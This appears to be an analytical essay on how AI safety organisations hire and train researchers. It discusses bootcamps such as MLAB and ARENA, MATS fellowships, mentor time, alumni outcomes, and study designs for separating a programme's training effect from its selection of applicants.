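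A reader who replied to Transformer called the criticism a few years out of date, because training programmes now recruit from well beyond the original community. BlueDot, for instance, pays for advertisements on LinkedIn. The reply is fair about training but less convincing about jobs. The professionals interviewed in 2026 had heard that the field was inviting people to join, but many were still struggling to get hired.

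### The case for hiring people with shared aims

Employers can reasonably reply that hiring someone with the wrong aims may do more harm than hiring someone with too little skill. A supervisor will usually notice within weeks that an engineer's code does not work. A capable researcher who mainly wants publications may produce good papers for years on questions that make little difference to safety, without anyone seeing a problem. The researcher may also take what they have learned to a company that uses it to build more powerful systems. Under the hiring rule described earlier, if a failure would take three times as long to notice, an employer needs a much higher chance of success to justify making an offer.

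Shared aims matter most where staff have a lot of freedom. At MIRI, engineers made many of the decisions about what to build, so a manager could not correct their priorities by assigning different tasks. Shared aims matter less for someone who builds a specified tool and has a colleague to check it.

Soares observed in the 2018 update that many people who end up agreeing with MIRI find its outlook strange at first and change their minds only after months or years. An employer in a hurry may not want to pay a researcher for those months, but screening for agreement at the start will also turn away people who would have come to agree later.

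Years of unpaid involvement in a community are harder to fake than an interview answer, so they provide some evidence that an applicant shares an organisation's aims. To see how much, suppose that half of 400 applicants share those aims, and that 60% of these 200 have a record of involvement, compared with 15% of the other 200.

| | Share the aims | Do not | Proportion who share the aims |
|---|---|---|---|
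| Record of involvement | 120 | 30 | 80% |
| No record | 80 | 170 | 32% |

An employer who considers only people with a record of involvement raises the chance that a candidate shares its aims from 50% to 80%, but loses 80 of the 200 people who share them. If involvement has nothing to do with ability, it also loses about 40% of the best researchers among those 200. A record is useful for deciding how closely to question someone about their aims, but requiring one excludes too many suitable people.

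Another reader who replied to Transformer went further, arguing that a closed group is necessary for fast, excellent research and that outside interference would destroy it. The reader's examples were individual scientists such as Newton and Einstein, whose careers show very little about how an organisation should choose its staff.

### What would settle the dispute

The two sides disagree about facts that employers could check. A group of organisations could record whether each new researcher came through personal contacts, and how they scored on a work test graded without names. Two years later, someone who did not know how each person was hired would assess their research. If strangers did better than acquaintances with the same score, employers had probably been holding strangers to too high a standard. The comparison could mislead, though, because the strangers who were hired may have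 had other strengths that the test did not measure.

To learn about people's aims, the organisations would also record which problems they chose when free to choose, and where they went when they left. Judges from the same network might prefer the choices they would have made, so some judges should come from other fields. To check for shared errors, the organisations could give insiders and outsiders the same draft papers and see who found which flaws. If able outsiders regularly found mistakes that insiders overlooked, a team would have a reason to hire some of them, even if that took more time and the team trusted them less.

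Such a study would need about 150 hires in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 60% and 75%. No small organisation could collect that many, and even a dozen organisations together would need years. Fellowships could produce an answer sooner because their intakes are much larger.

### Keeping the information and widening entry

An organisation can make better use of references. It can mark the work test before anyone looks up whom a candidate knows, so that a familiar name does not affect the score. It can then ask every referee the same questions, including how many people they have supervised at a similar stage, where this candidate ranks among them, and what the best of them went on to do. In a twenty-minute call with a professor it does not know, the employer will learn something about the professor's standards, which it can use when another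 of their students applies.

Questions about aims can test a candidate's reasoning rather than whether they belong to the AI safety community. An interviewer might explain the organisation's research plan in plain language, ask for the strongest objection to it, and then ask what the candidate would work on if the objection were right. A thoughtful critic who doesn't know the community's vocabulary can do well on these questions, and will find them easier than a candidate who has only memorised the approved opinions.

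New staff can begin with a project that the organisation is willing to publish, and see more of the private work as colleagues get to know them. Published work also gives them something to show a later employer. Before new staff join, the organisation should explain the reasons for its confidentiality rules. It should also name someone outside the line of management who can read the private work and hear complaints about the rules.

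Candidates also need references on the employer, and one that publishes little could let finalists talk to a current researcher and a former employee without a manager present. One of the 2026 interviewees described how other industries handle criticism of the hiring process, by giving each applicant a contact who takes no part in the decision and passes comments between the applicant and the employer. Several small organisations could share such a contact and receive the comments in batches, so that none of them could tell which applicant had complained.

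## Training people instead of finding them

Better tests, trials and references only help an organisation choose among the people who apply. If too few applicants can do the work, somebody has to train more people to do it. A newcomer can take an engineering bootcamp, do research under a mentor, or try to learn how to find new research directions. These kinds of training take very different amounts of senior researchers' time.

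| Training | What people learn | Length | Senior researchers' time per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering bootcamp | Building, training and testing machine learning models | Three to six weeks | Very little, since teaching assistants do most of the teaching |
| Mentored research | Taking a project from a question to a written result | Ten to twelve weeks, often with a further four months | About 20 to 30 hours in the first ten weeks |
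| Training of originators | Finding a research direction and defending it | Months to years | Many long conversations with several experts |

### Engineering bootcamps

Redwood Research held its first Machine Learning for Alignment Bootcamp in Berkeley in January 2022, with 28 participants. Redwood's *Apply to the second ML for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB 2) in Berkeley* describes the timetable. Participants, who had to be strong programmers already, spent about eight hours a day programming in pairs, on top of lectures and reading. In the first week they built an image-recognition network layer by layer. In the second they wrote their own versions of the language models BERT and GPT-2. In the third they split the training of a model across several processors and studied reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. The fourth week was for optional projects and talks with alignment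 researchers.

The main curriculum contained hardly any material on alignment. Buck Shlegeris favoured this approach because he thought alignment experiments on machine learning systems needed the same skills as understanding those systems in general. He also thought people learned faster from small exercises than from reading papers or reproducing them in full, because they found out sooner whether they had got something right.

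These exercises have known answers, unlike research, so a teaching assistant can mark them. Redwood accepted assistants who did not yet know all the material if they had a free month to study it. Senior researchers had to design the course but not sit with each participant. The course cost more money because Redwood paid for participants' travel, housing and food, as well as the assistants' wages.

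Redwood Research made offers to four of the participants, three of whom accepted, and also hired three of the teaching assistants. About two thirds of the participants were students who could not start a job straight away, so the four offers went to a group of roughly nine who could. Redwood hired about one participant for every nine places, whereas MIRI's workshops produced at best one new researcher for every 30 places. But Redwood was growing at a rate it later thought too fast, so a lower hiring standard may explain some of the difference.

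The Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator (ARENA), a bootcamp in London, adopted much of Redwood's approach. *ARENA 2.0*, by O'Rourke and McDougall, describes its second course, which lasted six weeks in 2023. They found it expensive and thought they could keep most of its value on a much smaller budget. Open Philanthropy granted ARENA £245,895 in 2024. If all of it went on that autumn's course, which ARENA says had 33 participants, the cost was about £7,500 per participant.

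ARENA's latest course ran from 25 May to 26 June 2026. It received 571 applications, and 26 people finished. The organisers give the number selected as 30 in one place and 35 in another. The higher figure fits better, because eight of those selected could not attend and 27 people started. Participants in this course and the previous one, in January and February, rated their own skills before and after.

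| Average self-rating out of ten | January–February 2026 | May–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 3.7 to 7.0 | 3.7 to 6.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 4.0 to 7.0 | 3.0 to 6.0 |
| Evaluating language models | 4.5 to 7.9 | 3.7 to 7.3 |

Participants probably learned a lot, but self-ratings are a poor measure of how much. Someone who has just spent a week on a subject may feel more competent than they are, and someone who rates a course highly may also overrate its effects. O'Rourke and McDougall already wanted measures other than self-reports in 2023. ARENA could set similar exercises at the beginning and the end, and give them to a marker who doesn't know which came first.

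Participants in the summer course estimated that the four taught weeks would have taken them 9.6 weeks to learn alone. The estimated saving ranged from a couple of days for evaluations to more than two weeks for reinforcement learning. One participant said the course had not made learning much faster, but had provided the structure and motivation to do it at all. If that is true of many others, a cheaper format might work nearly as well. TARA's *Widening AI Safety's Talent Pipeline* describes a 14-week, part-time course for people who can't leave their jobs, studies or families for months. Such a course could also reach some of the experienced engineers whom small organisations want.

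ARENA's job figures were collected as each course ended, which is too early to count jobs. At the end of the summer course, six of the 26 participants had full-time posts in AI safety, but all six had received their offers before it began. Another six were in hiring processes, two of them because of the course. At the end of the previous course, four of 29 participants were in hiring processes, and one of them credited ARENA. Across both courses, then, three of 55 participants were in a hiring process because of ARENA, though many of the others were applying or planning to apply. A survey a year later would be more informative, especially if it asked which employers had seen the participant's work.

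AI agents may also change what a bootcamp should teach. Agentic coding was among the topics that participants in the summer course most often wanted added. As agents write more of the code, having built a language model by hand will help an engineer mainly to notice when an agent has built one badly. But a bootcamp gives little practice at choosing the next experiment, beyond a short project at the end.

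### Research under a mentor

A fellowship gives people more practice at making research decisions. In winter 2023–24, MATS had 63 fellows and 20 mentors for a ten-week research phase. Each fellow met a mentor at least once a week. Mentors usually helped shape the project, though some assigned one or offered a list of options. Halfway through, every fellow wrote a plan that named a risk from AI, explained how research might reduce it, and set out a project. Former fellows marked the plans. At the end, fellows gave ten-minute talks to their peers and other researchers.

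Some activities competed with the research. MATS held weekly discussions about AI strategy for seven weeks. The median fellow went to four, and about half of the fellows would have preferred fewer. MATS then made the next round of discussions opt-in.

The median MATS fellow received two hours of a mentor's time a week, and the average was three. With 63 fellows and 20 mentors, the average mentor must have spent more than nine hours a week with fellows, not counting preparation. Nearly all the mentors said another fellow would have slowed their own projects. About three quarters said that without MATS they would have spent the time on research they were already doing. Many had hoped mentoring would advance that research, but fewer found that it did.

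MATS also tried to save mentors' time by using research managers, who met fellows every week, asked what was holding them up and reported to the mentor. Mentors estimated that this gave them a mean of nine extra productive hours over the ten weeks, with a median of four. That is far less than the two hours a week per junior in the earlier illustration of research managers. One reason may be that the managers' help often didn't replace work by the mentors, more than half of whom said they would probably not have given it themselves. The median fellow estimated a gain of ten productive hours. So these managers seem to have improved the supervision more than they increased the number of people each mentor could supervise.

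By summer 2026, according to MATS, the programme placed about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors. The number of fellows had roughly doubled while the number of mentors had grown fivefold, so the ratio fell from about three fellows per mentor to just over one. Fellows may not get three times as much attention, because several mentors now share a team. But the figures suggest that MATS needed many more mentors to grow, even with research managers to help them. MATS offered each summer fellow a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 for computing in its call for applications, which comes to about $3.2 million for 120 fellows before housing and offices.

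Ten weeks is often too short to finish a project. In 2024, MATS accepted 36 of the 50 winter fellows who applied for a four-month extension. Most felt that they had only just gained momentum in the first phase and were far from a publishable result. During the extension they met their mentors less often and made more decisions alone. About 75% published a paper, a blog post or code. Many described the extension as the only part of the programme in which they produced work that others could assess. This supports the view of employers who thought three months was too short to judge independence.

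Not all of the 36 fellows who continued found jobs easily. About five months after the extension, MATS heard from 18 of them. Eleven worked full-time on AI safety, four did some safety work and three had no job. Six were independent researchers and four were doing doctorates. MATS reports one fellow at an established organisation in one passage and apparently about three in another, so small organisations had hired very few of this group. Most of the fellows had hoped to join a leading AI company, but MATS found no clear case of anyone who had planned this and succeeded.

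Earlier that year, the mentors had been more optimistic. They thought that 23 of the 56 fellows they assessed could get an offer from a safety team at an AI company within a year if they wanted one, and that 43 could be first author of a paper at a top conference. The later results do not prove the mentors wrong, because some of the strongest fellows may have found jobs without needing the extension, or may not have answered the survey. But a fellow whom a mentor considers good enough for a job still needs an employer with a post to fill. The fellows worried that companies wanted three to five years of engineering experience, which no fellowship can provide.

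### People who set research directions

MATS's 2024 interviews covered training as well as hiring. Yams and colleagues thought that iterators, who work quickly through experiments, were fairly straightforward to train. Someone with proven technical ability could become a useful researcher fairly soon if a programme gave them a problem and a community, though people from outside AI safety might need six months or more of preparation. Connectors, who originate research directions, were much harder to train because they needed to argue with experts, who had little time and often worked in offices closed to outsiders.

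A trainee can also become attached to a theory too early. If they don't explain it in terms other researchers understand, it may be dismissed, and the trainee loses the criticism that would have improved it. Several employers added that people with a strong research vision tended to be less willing to compromise. The study therefore suggests that programmes for connectors should teach them to work with others as well as to think for themselves.

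In 2022, Conjecture hosted Refine, a three-month programme that paid newcomers while they developed new research directions. Three months looks short for this, since Conjecture's own founders needed eight months to judge their plans.

Gretta Duleba spent most of her first months in alignment research studying, and her experience suggests that progress is slow even with a good teacher. A few hours of John Wentworth's explanations kept her busy for about a week, so he could probably teach several people like her at once. This is one person's report, and a year of study may still prove worthwhile.

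Organisers struggle to know whether such teaching has worked. A bootcamp can test whether someone's model runs, and a fellowship can count papers, but a new research direction may take years to evaluate. MIRI pursued one for years before its leaders lost hope in it. Judging trainees after three months would mostly measure how persuasive they are.

In 2024 few organisations wanted to hire people trained to originate research directions, unless they already had a strong record of useful ideas. Funders of independent researchers also preferred proposals that built on existing work to a large number of speculative new programmes. The argument for training originators anyway is that one good research direction can provide work for many others. *Any recommendation to the juniors on where/how to gain career capital* argues that training people to set directions may be worth more to the field than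 training people to follow existing ones, and this could become more true as AI takes over routine experiments.

There may be a less expensive way to train originators. Yams and colleagues suggest that some iterators, perhaps including Ethan Perez, develop research taste by running many experiments and discussing the results widely. They do useful work while they learn, so an employer doesn't have to pay for years of study that produce nothing. A mentor could assign the first project, let the fellow choose the second from a list, and ask them to propose the third. This seems better for a small organisation than a separate programme for originators, at least in experimental work. In theoretical work there may be no quick experiments to learn from.

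### What happened to the people MATS trained

MATS reports that 80% of its alumni who graduated before 2025 work directly in AI safety or security, and that 10% have co-founded active AI safety start-ups. Żurek's review, *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, mentions another count across several programmes that also found about 80%, though the person who made it warned that it might be unreliable. Żurek doubts that the true share for all advanced fellowships is much higher. She thinks it could well be lower for programmes that are short or remote, or that admit people with less interest in AI safety.

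The 80% figure could also include people in very different positions, such as a researcher with a permanent post, a doctoral student and someone living on a small grant. Of the 18 people MATS followed after the 2024 extension, 15 (83%) did at least some safety work, but few of them had a job at a safety organisation. An employer who wants to know whether a fellowship produces independent researchers would learn more from the number of alumni who have since led a project.

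In MATS's 2024 alumni survey, three respondents who had completed the programme before that winter said they were working or interning on AI capabilities. The survey gives little support to some people's fear that such programmes mainly train staff to make AI more powerful, though alumni who had left for such work might have been less inclined to reply.

MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025 and received 123 replies. The unsigned analyses of MATS's selection summarise what respondents thought had helped them.

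| What helped | Mentions |
|---|---|
| Research or technical skill | 32 |
| A stronger CV | 30 |
| Professional connections | 24 |
| A reference from a mentor | 21 |
| Individual support from MATS staff | 13 |
| Something else | 6 |

MATS wrote in its summary that connections and a stronger CV dominated the list, and that alumni mentioned skill less often. In the table, skill was the most mentioned single item, but the CV, connections and references together received 75 mentions, more than twice as many as skill. Alumni therefore appear to have credited MATS with making them easier to hire as well as better at research. The difference matters to a small organisation because a fellow who has become more skilled will need less supervision, while one who has only gained a better CV will not.

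The survey is a weak guide to alumni as a whole. Only ten respondents in the outcomes table had last taken part in winter 2023–24 or its extension, although 63 people were fellows that winter. Successful and enthusiastic alumni were probably more likely to answer. The employment columns also overlap so heavily that they can't show who hired whom. For instance, 94% of the 18 respondents from the most recent group appear under AI safety organisations and 100% under leading AI companies.

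### Separating training from selection

Even a perfect survey would not show how much MATS had improved its fellows, because MATS chose them for their promise. Yams and colleagues consider it more reliable to select people who are "90 percent of the way there" than to train even a fast learner from scratch, because the necessary skills usually take years to develop.

Suppose that 80% of fellows go on to work in AI safety, and that 65% of the same people would have done so without the fellowship. Suppose also that 25% of rejected applicants enter the field. The gap between fellows and rejected applicants is 55 percentage points, which divides into

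(80 − 65) + (65 − 25) = 15 + 40.

The fellowship caused 15 points of the difference, and the other 40 come from selecting people who were already more likely to enter the field. MATS can observe the 80% and could find out the 25%, but nobody can observe the 65% of fellows who would have entered the field without the fellowship, because they all attended it. A programme that taught nothing could still report a high placement rate if it selected people who were likely to enter the field anyway.

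At the start of the winter 2023–24 MATS programme, eight fellows said that without it they would most likely have been doing alignment research under another mentor. Many of the others mentioned technical jobs outside safety, coursework or independent research. These answers suggest that MATS changed how most of them spent that winter. They don't show how much it changed their careers, because some fellows might have entered the field a year later anyway.

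A better method is to compare applicants who were barely accepted with those who were barely rejected. If two people are almost equally promising and only one receives an offer, later differences between them are more likely to come from the fellowship. MATS's records for summer 2026 contain two cutoffs that might allow this comparison.

The composite score cutoff would not help much, because people just above it had almost no chance of a place, so hardly anyone near it on either side attended.

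The mentors' own rankings are more promising. About 63 of the people they shortlisted did not receive offers. An analyst could compare these 63 with the 63 lowest-ranked people who did receive offers, and allow for rank with the equation

*y* = *a* + *τD* + *br* + *e*.

Here *y* is the outcome, such as whether the person leads a safety project two years later. *D* is 1 for people with an offer and 0 for the others, *r* is how far above or below the cut-off the mentor ranked them, *a* and *b* are constants, and *e* is everything else. If only rank mattered, outcomes would worsen gradually down the list. A sudden drop at the cut-off, measured by *τ*, would be the effect of an offer.

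One intake is probably too small. With 63 people on each side, even a simple comparison would reliably detect only gaps of about 22 percentage points or more, such as 80% against 58%. Four similar intakes would reduce this to about 11 points, but adjusting for rank would require still more people. The analyst should keep anyone who turned down an offer in the group that received one, because people who decline may have better prospects. Looking up papers and employers in public records would also be safer than relying on a survey, since rejected applicants have little reason to answer one.

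Many applicants who narrowly missed a place at MATS would go to another fellowship or get in the following year. The comparison would therefore measure how much more MATS helps than the next best option, not how much mentored research helps compared with none. The result would also apply only to people near the cut-off. The best fellows might gain less, because they would have succeeded anyway, or more, because they could make better use of a mentor.

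A lottery would give a clearer answer. MATS has said that the applicants it narrowly rejects are generally quite talented, so it would lose little by drawing the last few places at random from people whom mentors ranked about equally. The random places suggested earlier for checking the coding test could also serve this purpose if MATS followed up the people who lost the draw as well. ARENA could do the same after its interviews and find out how many of its participants would have learned the material anyway.

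### What small organisations gain and lose

Until a programme runs such a comparison, small organisations can't know how much it improved its graduates. They can still benefit from hiring those graduates, because someone else has already selected them and paid for months of practice.

Suppose training a junior takes four months of a researcher's time, and the junior then adds value worth half a month of that time for every month they stay. The organisation breaks even after eight months. If a larger company hires the junior after six, the organisation has lost a month overall. If an outside programme had provided the training, the organisation would be three months ahead. An employer that expects to lose its staff quickly therefore has good reason to leave general training to others and teach only what its own research requires.

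Larger companies take an interest in the graduates. Straight after ARENA's 2023 course, recruiters from OpenAI and Anthropic asked the organisers which participants they would recommend, as O'Rourke and McDougall report, and OpenAI hired one of them. When 23 MATS fellows said in winter 2023–24 which employers they wanted to meet at a careers fair, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI were the most popular, though this doesn't show where the fellows went to work. In the group that MATS followed up that year, a shortage of jobs was a bigger problem than companies hiring all the fellows.

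People in the field disagree about whether it matters if AI companies hire the graduates. Critics object that philanthropists are paying to train staff for companies that could easily afford to do it themselves, while governments and non-profits have more trouble recruiting. Others reply that safety teams at these companies do useful work, can study the most advanced models directly, and are good places for junior researchers to learn engineering. On this view, a small organisation may lose a recruit without any loss to the field. Some graduates later become mentors, and Anthropic and OpenAI staff already supervise MATS fellows.

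Small organisations have some influence over where graduates want to go. MATS found that most fellows that winter worked on subjects in which AI companies had leading teams, and that fellows generally wanted to continue the same research. If more mentors came from small organisations, more fellows would probably finish with skills and interests that suited those organisations. Mentoring each fellow would take 20 to 30 hours over ten weeks. A group with two senior researchers might find that time hard to spare, but it would not have to pay for the fellow's stipend or computing.

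Other graduates start organisations of their own. MATS quotes Marius Hobbhahn, a former fellow who runs Apollo Research, as saying that Apollo "almost certainly would not have happened without MATS". The quotation comes from an advertisement for the programme, but Hobbhahn is well placed to know. Apollo now competes with other small organisations for researchers and engineers. Hobbhahn also supervises new researchers as a MATS mentor, and in 2026 he spoke to ARENA's participants about careers.
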